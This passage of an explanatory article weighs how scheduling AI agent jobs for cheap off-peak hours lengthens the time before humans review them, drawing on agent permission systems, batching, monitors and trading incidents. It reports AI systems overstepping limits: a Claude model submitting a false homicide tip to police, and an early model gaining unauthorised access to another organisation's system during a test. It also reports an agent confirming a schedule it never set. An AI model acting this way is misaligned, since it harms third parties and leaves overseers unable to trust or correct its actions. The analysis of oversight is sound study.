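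Their optimal schedule for 15 October 2025 starts charging the car at 12:15 a.m., the washing machine at 2:30 and the dishwasher at 2:45. From 2:45 until the dishwasher finishes at 4:15, the three together draw 11.2 kilowatts, which would exceed the British study's 9-kilowatt limit. The washing machine and dishwasher also run while everyone in the house is likely to be asleep, so if a hose came loose, the kitchen would flood until somebody woke up. The schedule still counts as optimal because the calculation includes only prices, running times and deadlines.

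Workplace car charging is a starker example. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) used 20 days of charging records from a California site where electricity cost 45 cents from 4 to 9 p.m. and 12 cents otherwise. The optimal schedule cost $100.83 a day. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working without tools, produced a schedule that cost $62.84, but it left cars 265 kilowatt-hours short, compared with 28 for the optimal schedule, and fully charged 28% of them, compared with 71%. When the same model passed the problem to an optimisation program, it matched the optimal schedule on every measure.

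The optimisation program kept charging the cars because Rojas and colleagues had set a million-dollar penalty for each undelivered kilowatt-hour. Without it, the cheapest plan would have been to charge no cars. The amount is arbitrary, but only the penalty makes the calculation account for drivers who need to get home.

A smaller change can also move work to another time of day. In the British study, the agent sometimes received a forecast of the household's solar power as well as the electricity prices. On one overcast day, it then moved the washing machine and dishwasher from night to daytime but left the car's charging time unchanged. Across all overcast days, this saved 14p a day. The agent moved the appliances because its formula now accounted for solar power, and adding a term for supervision could have a similar effect.

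Most of these models are no longer new. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and newer models may well make fewer scheduling mistakes. But if the formula stayed the same, a better model would more reliably choose the hour when no one is watching.

### An agent that picks its own interval

Timing by price already occurs on a much smaller scale in Claude Code's self-paced loops, where the agent chooses a delay of one minute to one hour before the next round. The agent can also end the loop when the task is complete. If it does neither by the end of a round, the software schedules one more round about 20 minutes later. Similar loops in Nous Research's Hermes start with a one-minute delay by default.

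The length of these delays matters because the model keeps no memory between requests. Claude Code sends the whole conversation again each time, and the provider stores a processed copy, called a prompt cache, for a limited period. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, this period is five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used the copy. Reading from the cache costs between 2.5% and 10% of the normal input price, depending on the model. After the copy expires, the customer pays 125% of the normal price to process and store the text again.

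For a conversation of 200,000 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, that means four cents while the cache lasts and a dollar after it expires. The next table shows what running a loop for an hour would cost, excluding the new text in each round, which costs the same whatever the delay.

| Time between rounds | Cost per round | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 min 45 s | $0.04 | $0.51 |
| 6 min | $1.00 | $10.00 |
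| 20 min | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 60 min | $1.00 | $1.00 |

In the table, checking slightly more often than every five minutes is cheaper than checking once an hour, and checking every six minutes is the worst choice. Claude Code starts most recurring tasks a little late so that they don't all reach Anthropic's servers at once, but it starts each run of a five-minute task 15 seconds early. Anthropic explains that a run exactly five minutes after the last one would just miss the cache.

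This rule matters to customers who pay by the token. Subscribers who stay within their plan's included usage get a one-hour cache for their main conversation, according to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, so they have no reason to hurry at the five-minute mark. A difference of 15 seconds doesn't affect anyone's review of the work. But the rule is a working example of software that times an agent's actions to suit the price of computing, and most users would never notice it.

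The ordinary delays can matter more. A daily task in Claude Code may start up to 30 minutes late, with the same delay each day. If someone schedules it for 4:45 p.m. so she can watch it before leaving at 5:00, it may begin at 5:15. The program displays the adjusted time of the next run, but she would have to check it to learn about the delay.

In its advice on controlling usage, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) tells users to match a loop's interval to how often what they are watching changes. That is sensible for an agent that only watches, but one of the guide's examples checks a proposed code change every five minutes, answers review comments and fixes failing tests. If a developer started this loop at 5 p.m. on a Friday and left her computer on, the loop could run about 800 times by 9 a.m. on Monday. When setting the interval for a loop that makes changes, it would be reasonable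 to also consider how often somebody reads the results.

Anthropic limits what some of these loops may do. Recurring tasks of this kind expire after seven days. When the user starts a loop without instructions, the agent follows a built-in maintenance prompt that lets it delete things or push code to a shared server only to continue something the conversation already authorised. This restriction applies at all hours and makes a harmful action less likely, but it doesn't change how long one would go unnoticed.

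### Adding the cost of being unwatched

A scheduler could take supervision into account in the same way as delay, by adding its expected cost to the total for each start time. Let *p* be the chance that the job includes a harmful action, *D* the damage for each hour the harm goes unnoticed, and *L* the review lag at that time of the week. If the harm occurs, it costs *D* × *L* before anybody looks. It occurs with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *D* × *L*, and the full sum becomes

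total = bill + cost of delay + *p* × *D* × *L*

The agent can decide between running now and waiting by looking only at how much longer the lag would be if it waited. Waiting is worthwhile if the saving, minus any cost of delay, is greater than *p* × *D* × (extra lag).

Suppose waiting until 2 a.m. would save $20 on a job that has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action, and the damage would be $500 for each hour it goes unnoticed. Each hour before a reviewer sees the result then has an expected cost of 50 cents. On a weekday, a reviewer who works nine to five sees the result of a 2 a.m. run seven hours later, so the expected cost of the delay is $3.50 and waiting saves a net $16.50. If the job runs at 2 a.m. on Saturday, the reviewer doesn't see the result for 55 hours. The expected cost rises to $27.50, and waiting loses $7.50. Waiting breaks even when the delay is 40 hours ($20 ÷ $0.50).

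For a job that arrives at 4 p.m. on Friday, the sensible answer may be to wait longer rather than to run at once. If computing is equally cheap at 2 a.m. on each of the following nights, the agent has these options:

| When the job runs | Saving | Expected cost of the lag | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 4 p.m. | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Saturday, 2 a.m. | $20 | $27.50 | −$7.50 |
| Sunday, 2 a.m. | $20 | $15.50 | $4.50 |
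| Monday, 2 a.m. | $20 | $3.50 | $16.50 |

An agent that considered only price would have no reason to prefer Monday and would probably choose the first cheap night, which is the worst of the four. With the extra term, it would wait 58 hours and run the job shortly before the reviewer came back. Waiting that long is better than running the job on Friday afternoon as long as the delay costs less than about 28 cents an hour.

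Under this formula, waiting looks much worse when the saving is small. DeepSeek's tariff saved an owner in Beijing about two dollars for letting a Friday-afternoon job wait, which added 63 hours of lag. At the same illustrative risk, the expected damage from those hours is $31.50, or 15 times the saving. Running ten thousand such jobs doesn't change that ratio, because the expected damage grows along with the saving. If the job only reads and summarises, though, *p* is close to zero and the owner may as well wait and save the two dollars.

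These inputs are invented, and changing them can change the answer. If the chance of harm is 1% instead of 0.1%, the break-even lag falls from 40 hours to four, and the agent should not wait even on a weekday night. If the chance is 0.01%, the break-even lag rises to 400 hours, which is longer than any weekend.

Few owners could tell these three cases apart. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent runs produce no harmful action, an owner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that it is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs of similar work, which would take an office that runs the job once a night more than eight years. An owner could ask the agent for its own estimate, but Claude and Gemini didn't reliably act on a deadline they had just stated correctly, and an agent's estimate of its own error rate is harder to check than a deadline.

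Damage doesn't always build up at a steady rate either. If an agent puts the wrong prices on a website that sells only to offices, hardly anybody will place an order before Monday morning. A mistake made at 2 a.m. on Saturday might then cost less than one made at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday and noticed an hour later. If the agent exposes customers' passwords instead, the damage builds up all weekend. To account for these differences, the scheduler would replace *D* × *L* with the sum of the damage expected in each hour until the review, so that quiet hours add little.

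The formula also leaves out the chance that the reviewer prevents the damage rather than just cutting it short. In the daytime she may be able to stop a deletion as it begins, for example. Suppose the deletion would cause a one-off loss of $30,000 and she has a 50% chance of stopping it if she is there. Giving up that chance costs 0.1% × 50% × $30,000 = $15. Adding the $3.50 for the seven-hour lag brings the total to $18.50, so waiting until 2 a.m. on a weekday gains only $1.50 after subtracting this from the $20 saving.

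The review lag is the easiest of the three quantities to find. The Austrian agent read a calendar entry titled "Working Hours - in Office" to work out when the car had to be ready. A similar agent could check the reviewer's calendar, including her holidays, to find out when she will next be at work. An owner who can't estimate *p* and *D* could instead set a maximum lag, such as eight hours for any job that deletes records. The scheduler would treat this limit like a deadline, and the rule-based check that Jonah and colleagues recommend could enforce it.

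## Does waiting or batching weaken human review?

Waiting usually weakens human review, but it can strengthen review if somebody checks the job before it runs. When an agent starts at once, the person who asked for the work is probably still at her desk and remembers why she wanted it. If the agent starts ten hours later, she has to give permission in advance, circumstances may have changed, and she finds the results in a pile with others the next morning. Review lag measures only how soon she looks at the results. She may also review them less well, because she has forgotten the context or has 47 other results to read.

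### Permission given in advance

An engineer working alongside Claude Code can read each command the agent proposes and allow or refuse it. As of November 2026, a second model usually makes that decision in Claude Code's cloud scheduled tasks, which can run while she is asleep. Runs normally start in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which this model, a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the owner's approval. The owner doesn't choose a permission mode when she creates the task.

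A run still stops for a human answer if an action matches a rule that tells the agent to ask every time, or if the classifier has blocked the agent repeatedly. The question waits in the run's session until someone answers it. If the agent stops at 2:10 a.m. and the engineer arrives at nine, the job sits idle for almost seven hours and then continues while she is there to watch. She still decides whether to approve the action, but the delay loses her most of a night's work. A colleague on the night shift probably couldn't answer for her, because each task belongs to one person's account and isn't shared with teammates.

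Anthropic also limits what the stored instruction can authorise. The agent treats the instruction as an assignment, but the instruction "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run". If the engineer ended hers with "I approve all deletions", the agent could not treat that as approval for a deletion that came up at 2:10.

Owners who dislike these interruptions can remove many of them. *Claude Scheduled Tasks*, a guide on the website of the software company Fast.io, covers the version that runs on the user's own computer. It recommends running each new task once by hand and choosing "always allow" at each permission prompt. Later runs use the same tools without further approval. The owner reviews the first run closely and may never watch another. This approach works well if every run resembles the first, but someone who allows a deletion tool after seeing it remove twelve test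 records may also have allowed it to remove forty thousand real ones.

The list of past runs can mislead her too. Claude Code marks a run "Succeeded" if the session ended without reporting a failure, whether or not the agent did the work. If the network blocked a request or a connection was missing, only the transcript shows it. The engineer can ask Claude why last night's run did nothing, and it will read the log and explain. That saves her time, but she then relies on a model's account of what an agent did, and that account may be wrong. In the British home-energy trials, Claude sometimes confirmed a schedule without calling the tool that sets it.

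Advance permission is a smaller loss if live approval was not worth much to begin with. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of manual permission prompts. That could mean that people click "yes" without reading, or that nearly all the requests were fine. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful and the user refuses seven of the hundred. At that same 93% acceptance rate, her chance of stopping the harmful request is 7% if she refuses at random and may be close to 100% if she reads carefully.

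Some evidence suggests that the prompts wear people down. Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes Martin Emde, a developer who had seen "permission fatigue" slow his team. He has since started 2,425 sessions, mostly in auto mode. By his team's count, the classifier refused something in roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. If people refused 7% of prompts at random and each session had 20 prompts, about 77% of sessions would include a refusal. The classifier may therefore refuse actions less often than people did, although people also refuse harmless actions because they want the work done differently. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions got through, and Anthropic, which sells auto mode, chose which customer to feature.

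An owner therefore loses the most by approving in advance when a request is rare and serious enough that she would have stopped to read it. A classifier may well do better than she would on the fortieth routine request of an afternoon, because fatigue doesn't affect it.

### Between the decision and the action

The engineer bases her instruction on what she knows about the database at 4 p.m. By 2 a.m. some customers may have logged in again, a colleague may have started using an old account for testing, or the evening backup may have failed. This is related to a fault programmers call "time of check to time of use", in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it.

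The size of the problem depends on which part of the work waits. If the agent lists the accounts at 2 a.m. and deletes them straight away, only the instruction is ten hours old. If it lists them at 4 p.m. and deletes them at 2 a.m., the list is ten hours old too. Suppose one unused account in 10,000 comes back into use every hour. After ten hours, about 40 of the 40,000 accounts on the list would belong to active customers. The agent can catch these by checking each account again just before deleting it. A list that waits overnight for a person's approval needs the same second check.

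Claude Code's cloud tasks make a fresh copy of the code for every run, so the agent works on the current version but may be following a prompt written months ago. On the user's own computer, the run can also be late. According to the Fast.io guide, a computer that was asleep at the scheduled time runs the task once when it wakes, for the most recent time it missed in the past seven days. A job scheduled for a quiet Sunday could start on Monday morning, when the whole office is using the system. The guide suggests putting a time limit in the prompt, such as an instruction to skip a code review if it is after 5 p.m.

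Waiting can also change who is around to notice a problem. Everything a cloud task does through the engineer's connected accounts, including code changes and Slack messages, appears under her name. A colleague on duty who sees a strange change at 2 a.m. may assume that she is awake and meant to make it, whereas at 4 p.m. he could walk over to her desk and ask.

In April 1986 a delay moved a safety test at the Chernobyl nuclear power station from one shift to another. During a planned shutdown of reactor 4, the staff wanted to find out whether a turbine that was slowing to a stop could power the cooling pumps for the minute or so that the backup diesel generators needed to take over. *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991) is the account of the senior officer on duty that night. By noon on 25 April the staff had cut the reactor's power to 50%, but the grid dispatcher forbade any further reduction from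 about 2 p.m. to 11:10 p.m. because another power plant was late in starting up. A new shift came on at midnight, and the reactor exploded less than an hour and a half later.

The dispatcher's order had the same effect as a price signal, because the grid's need for electricity pushed a risky procedure into the night. By most accounts the day shift had prepared for the test, while the night shift had little time to study the plan. Soon after midnight the reactor's power fell far below the level the test required. According to a timeline in NEI, a nuclear industry trade magazine, the operators could not bring it back up to that level because of several effects, including xenon poisoning, in which a by-product of the nuclear reaction absorbs the neutrons that keep the reaction going. At 1:03 a.m. they stabilised the reactor at 200 megawatts, about 6% of full power, and went ahead with the test.

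It is hard to say how much the change of shift contributed. According to the NEI timeline, the fall in power was not an operator's error, as people first thought, but probably came from failing equipment. Disabling an automatic shutdown at 12:43 a.m., which investigators once regarded as the fatal mistake, probably only delayed the accident by 39 seconds. Dyatlov, who served four years in prison, blamed the reactor's design entirely. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), a report by its advisers known as INSAG-7, updated the 1986 findings. It kept their general conclusions about the causes but shifted much of the emphasis from the operators to the design. The day shift would have had the same dangerous reactor. Better-prepared people might have abandoned the test when the power fell, but nobody can show that they would have.

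The nine extra hours at half power may not have made the reactor harder to control, because xenon poisoning builds up for some hours after a cut in power and then declines. The clearest parallel with AI agents is the handover between shifts. An agent that delays work from 4 p.m. to 2 a.m. can keep its full instructions, but the person on duty by then may never have seen them.

### Forty-eight results at nine o'clock

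Suppose an agent finishes 48 code changes overnight and each needs ten minutes of careful reading. If the engineer starts at nine, she opens the last one at 4:50 p.m. Reading at this pace adds almost four hours to the average review lag calculated earlier on the assumption that she cleared any backlog instantly. If she finished all 48 in an hour, she would spend only 75 seconds on each.

If the same 48 changes had arrived during the day, one every ten minutes, she would have spent the same eight hours reading, but she could have kept up and corrected the agent as it went. Suppose the agent has misunderstood the instructions and makes the same mistake in every change. During the day, she notices the mistake in the first or second change and stops the run. If the agent works overnight, all 48 changes contain the mistake before she sees any of them. If they are drafts, the company has wasted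 some computing, but if they are letters already sent to customers, 48 people have received a wrong letter.

Large piles of requests also tempt people to approve everything at once, as when a Citigroup trader in 2022 dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings. Anthropic's 93% acceptance rate covers prompts in general, so it doesn't show whether people accept more when twenty are waiting. They probably read the twentieth less carefully than the first, especially when each unanswered request is holding up a job that should have finished hours ago.

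A pile does have one advantage, which is that the reviewer can look at it as a whole. If the agent hands over its complete list before it deletes anything, the engineer can check a random sample. The chance that a sample of *m* rows contains at least one mistake is about

1 − (1 − *e*)^*m*

where *e* is the share of rows that are wrong. Suppose she checks 60 of the 40,000 rows.

| Share of rows that are wrong | Customers affected | Chance that she sees a mistake |
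|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 400 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 6% |

Checking 60 rows might take her half an hour and would almost certainly expose a serious misunderstanding, such as treating everyone who buys once a year as inactive. But if only 40 customers were wrongly listed, she would probably miss them. If the agent deleted each account as soon as it found it, she could check the same sample only after the accounts were gone.

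Batching therefore suits work where mistakes are common and similar and nothing takes effect until someone has reviewed it. It works poorly where one rare mistake does most of the damage, because a reviewer who checks only a sample or reads quickly is likely to miss it.

### When the checking waits too

Reviewers can also save money by waiting. A company might have a second model read the agent's logs and report anything suspicious, and could send the logs through a batch interface at half price. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, reading a log of 200,000 tokens costs about 80 cents at the ordinary rate and 40 cents in a batch. In the earlier example, each hour in which a harmful action might go unnoticed had an expected cost of 50 cents, so an extra wait of 48 minutes would cancel the saving.

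The wait matters only if somebody would have acted on the report sooner. If the agent finishes at 3 a.m. and the engineer arrives at nine, a batch that comes back within six hours doesn't delay her, and most of Anthropic's batches finish within an hour. But if she sends a log at 4 p.m., she could have the report within minutes at full price. If she uses a batch and it comes back at 5:30 p.m., after she has gone home, she reads it at nine the next morning. The company saves 40 cents, but the 17-hour delay has an expected cost of $8.50. In the worst case, the batch expires after 24 hours without an answer and the audit has to start again.

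Some automatic checks don't depend on anyone reading a report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's tests for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Even if the human doesn't see the alert until morning, the task has already stopped. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent tests. Such monitors can find a problem only after the agent has acted, so their value depends on how soon they run and whether they cover the right transcripts.

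In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a false tip, posing as a witness who had seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", although they prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The model was relying on permission given in advance, and a person watching the run could have stopped it from submitting the form.

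Nobody read the log for more than two months. According to police dates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the tip was from 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the company told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they had not noticed the tip themselves because it had gone into the site's records as spam and never reached an investigator, so the spam label limited the harm long before any human review did.

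The tip would probably have stayed undiscovered just as long if the model had sent it during working hours on a weekday. 18 July was a Saturday, but even if the weekend had kept a reviewer away for a full 64 hours, that would explain less than 4% of the 72 days.

The order in which Anthropic searched its records mattered more. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the search began in July with cybersecurity tests and later spread to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic looked for the most severe incidents before lesser ones. That order was sensible, but it meant that a fake murder tip had to wait until after possible break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of the tip and the other cases it covers as minimal.

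A more serious incident took even longer to surface. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test that staff had connected to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that included this incident. Staff found the set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. A person reading one of those a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years, so at that volume human reviewers see only the transcripts that software selects.

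All these incidents happened in a company's own tests, and nobody has suggested that a price determined when they ran. They still help in judging how much the hour matters. Suppose an office reads most of its agents' logs on the next working morning, and any it skips go unread for 72 days. Moving a job from a weekday night to 2 a.m. on Saturday adds 48 hours to the lag. Leaving a share *u* of the weekday logs unread adds about 1,721 × *u* hours to the average lag. The two delays are equal when *u* is 2.8%, or about one log in 36. If the office skips more than that, reading every log would shorten the average lag more than avoiding Saturday runs would. For an office that already reads every log, the hour matters more.

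### A job that hasn't started yet

While a job waits, somebody can still stop it. The owner of a Claude Code scheduled task can pause, edit or delete it at any time before it runs. Google's customers can cancel a deferred job while it is in the queue. If the engineer realised at 4:40 p.m. that she had named the wrong database, she could still correct the name in a clean-up scheduled for 2 a.m., but if the agent had started at 4 p.m., it would have finished by 4:30.

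The length of the wait is a poor guide to how useful it is. The job waits ten hours, from 4 p.m. to 2 a.m., but the engineer is at work for only one of them. A job she submits at 9 a.m. for the same night gives her eight working hours to reconsider, and one that arrives at 11 p.m. gives her none. In a deferred queue, she also doesn't know how long she has.

Her review is also limited because the queue contains only the instruction. She can spot a wrong database, a job that a colleague has already done, or a clean-up that would clash with tonight's backup. But she can't tell from the instruction that the agent will misjudge people who buy once a year.

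Whether waiting helps or hurts depends on *q*, the chance that someone catches the mistake in the queue, and *s*, the chance that someone would have stopped the agent in time if it had run immediately. For damage that happens all at once, such as a deletion without a backup, waiting is safer when *q* is greater than *s*, assuming that nobody is watching when the job runs. An email goes out in a second, so *s* is practically zero and even a careless look at the queue is an improvement. If a deletion takes half an hour and an attentive engineer is watching, *s* is much higher, and she would need to be very good at spotting the mistake in the queued instruction for waiting to be safer.

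For damage that grows by the hour, the lags matter too. Suppose she would see the result after *L*₀ hours if the job ran at once and after *L*₁ hours if it waited. The queue prevents a share *q* of the mistakes, so the expected time that a mistake goes unnoticed falls from *L*₀ to (1 − *q*) × *L*₁ only if

*q* > 1 − *L*₀ / *L*₁

| If the job runs at once | If it waits | Share of mistakes the queue check must catch |
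|---|---|---|
| She looks after 1 hour | 2 a.m. on a weekday, 7 hours | 86% |
| She looks after 1 hour | 2 a.m. on Saturday, 55 hours | 98% |
| It starts at 5 p.m. on a weekday as she leaves, 16 hours | 2 a.m. on a weekday, 7 hours | None |

Few people would catch 86% of mistakes by reading an instruction, so in the first two rows the job should run while she is there. In the last row, waiting is safer even if she never opens the queue. Starting the agent as she leaves the office adds no supervision, and a mistake made at 5 p.m. can do damage for sixteen hours, compared with seven for one made at 2 a.m.

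## What has automated trading shown about hours with few people on duty?

Automated trading has gone badly wrong both when few people were on duty and in the middle of a working afternoon. The best-documented case with few people on duty is a Citigroup trader's mistake on a bank holiday in 2022, where the lack of a limit on order size mattered more than the holiday.

### Programs that decide when to sell

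If a fund offered a million shares at once, the price would fall before it had sold most of them. Funds therefore use execution algorithms, programs that split a large order and decide when to send each part. One common type aims for the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, by following the day's usual trading pattern. If 12% of a share's trading usually takes place in the first half hour, the program sells about 12% of the order then. Other programs aim for a fixed percentage of live trading volume. If the target is 10% and 20,000 shares traded in the last minute, the program offers 2,000 in the next.

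Like an automated trading program, an agent that waits for cheap computing acts on an outside number that doesn't measure who is watching. However, a large sale can change the number that sets its pace, while one agent's job is far too small to move a provider's price.

This feedback contributed to the "flash crash" of Thursday 6 May 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the official American report. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market, and the value of waiting offers to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55% since the morning.

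High-frequency trading firms, which buy and resell within seconds, bought the first contracts and soon began trading them with one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Because the program's quota was 9% of volume, that trading would have raised it by some 2,400 contracts, 12 times what the firms had added to their holdings. The price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

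In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual orders with programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

An automatic pause of five seconds stopped the fall. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) explains that the exchange's system suspends trading when the next trade would move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied, then rose almost to its 2:32 level by 3:06 p.m. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

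This happened on a weekday afternoon, when trading firms had their usual staff at work, but having them there was little protection against a problem that developed in minutes. An official at one of the regulators called the choice of time "unfortunate", but only because the market was already under stress. The program kept selling for about six minutes after the pause, and sold more than half its contracts in that time. At other firms, automatic systems had stopped trading so that people could assess the situation. According to MarketWatch, some of these people switched to manual trading but could trade only some of the shares they usually handled, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

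### Citigroup's bank holiday

On Monday 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for building the list of shares was unavailable, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the firm. So at 8:54 a.m. the trader typed the order directly into the order system, but entered 58 million in the box for units of a share index instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order became a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

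The trader checked the size in only one field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index's price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a single alert appeared with 711 warnings, but only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, 65 of the warnings came from hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader overrode all the others without scrolling down. One of them concerned the total value of the basket, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount because of the missing data. A second window then showed that the rest of the basket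 was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The order went to a VWAP algorithm that was due to spread the sales over the rest of the day. Several automatic controls worked, as the FCA's rounded figures show:

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused some | 7 | $7bn |
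| The trading system suspended some after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| The rest stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

The team that usually monitored such orders was on leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the alert, it had handed over to a desk that mainly watched orders from outside clients. Within six seconds of the first order reaching the trading system, the software produced 284 notices of orders above $25 million. The covering desk escalated none of them. As share prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires to find out what was moving the market.

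Another team monitored trading, but its system had filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had long since found the mistake, more or less by luck. At 9:07 he or she opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system should have shown a position of plus $1.075 billion but showed minus $800 million, and the figure was growing. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside Britain had dropped by just over 4%. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

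### What the holiday explains

The sale may have gone on for 14 minutes because staff were on leave. The usual team might have realised that 284 oversized orders from one trader were a mistake. Citigroup sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute, so at an even pace, stopping the order after two minutes would have kept sales to around $200 million.

But the usual team might have missed it too. The PRA describes a fault in May 2021 that made Citigroup's systems send an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup's staff stopped the flow at 2:45. By then the system had generated more than a million orders, about half an hour's worth at that rate. People were available that afternoon, but a software bug had switched off the check that should have alerted them.

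The FCA found that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled the whole order before any of it reached the trading system, regardless of who was on leave. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but the London desk had none. London's main hard limit was $2 billion for each stock. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million each, nearly 12 times the value of the entire trade the trader had intended.

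Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody had reviewed it since. These gaps existed on every working day. The PRA had been raising concerns about Citigroup's controls since 2018, and in August 2020 the firm's own auditors reported that nobody checked whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

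On 2 May, the total limit would have helped Citigroup more than a full team, because it would have blocked the order before the first sale. Eleven days later, the firm added a limit of $4 billion, which is 69 times the intended trade and more than the $1.4 billion that was sold. A $58 million order mistakenly entered as $1 billion could pass the new limit, and the bank would then depend on its other limits, a warning the trader could dismiss and whoever was watching. A hard limit catches very large mistakes at any hour, but it has to leave room for the largest legitimate order, so mistakes smaller than that can get through.

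### Sterling after midnight

On 7 October 2016, shortly after 12:07 a.m. in London, the pound fell by nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds, according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, a post by Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace on the Bank of England's staff blog. It recovered most of the loss within ten minutes. *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), a press release on the official inquiry from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, puts the fall at around 9%. It attributes a significant role to the time of day, and also mentions traders who were hedging options and orders that sold automatically once the price had dropped far enough. Staff who knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions appear to have made the fall worse.

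It was already 8:07 a.m. in Tokyo, so the market had people on duty. But Noss and colleagues note that at some institutions the staff working at that hour may have had lower risk limits and less appetite for risk. This may help explain why some market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew. It is sensible for one bank to give its cover staff less authority, but if several banks do so at the same hour, a seller may find no buyers.

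Noss and colleagues also estimated that the sell orders they could observe should have moved the price by between 1.03% and 2.87%. That is enough to explain the first drop of 1.8%, but no more than about a third of the whole fall. They could not say how much of the rest came from cautious staff. An automatic pause in sterling futures may also have contributed, because some market makers rely on futures prices when they quote a price for the currency itself. In 2010, by contrast, a pause had stopped the fall.

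Few people want to trade pounds at that hour, so the market would be thin even with expert staff on duty. One night is not enough to separate the effect of a thin market from that of thin staffing. Only the staffing matters for most AI agents, because the immediate loss from a mistake such as deleting forty thousand database rows is the same at any hour.

### Rules that follow the software's hours

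The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires a firm to monitor its algorithms in real time "during the hours it is sending orders to trading venues". Both the trader in charge and a risk team that doesn't answer to the trader must do this. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm has to test its contact procedures for the hours when markets are closed. Britain kept its own version of the standard after leaving the EU.

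A firm that wants to trade at 2 a.m. therefore has to pay someone to watch the trading then. If the same rule applied to the database clean-up, which saved $5 by waiting until night, half an hour of a reviewer's time would probably cost more than the saving. A company with a hundred such jobs could still save money by having one reviewer watch them all, provided she could follow that many.

The regulation also requires a "kill" function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which person, desk or client is responsible for each order. It must also set maximum order sizes and limit how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches its repeat limit, the system shuts it off until a designated person turns it back on.

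A firm can send an order that its controls have blocked only if the risk team verifies it and a designated person authorises it, and the exception covers only that trade. An owner who clicks "always allow" for an AI agent gives much broader permission.

The permitted delay for an alert depends on the kind of harm. Alerts about disorderly trading must appear within five seconds. An automated system that looks for market manipulation must produce its alerts by the start of the next trading day. This difference makes sense because investigators can still pursue a manipulator the next morning, while a runaway program may do its damage within minutes.

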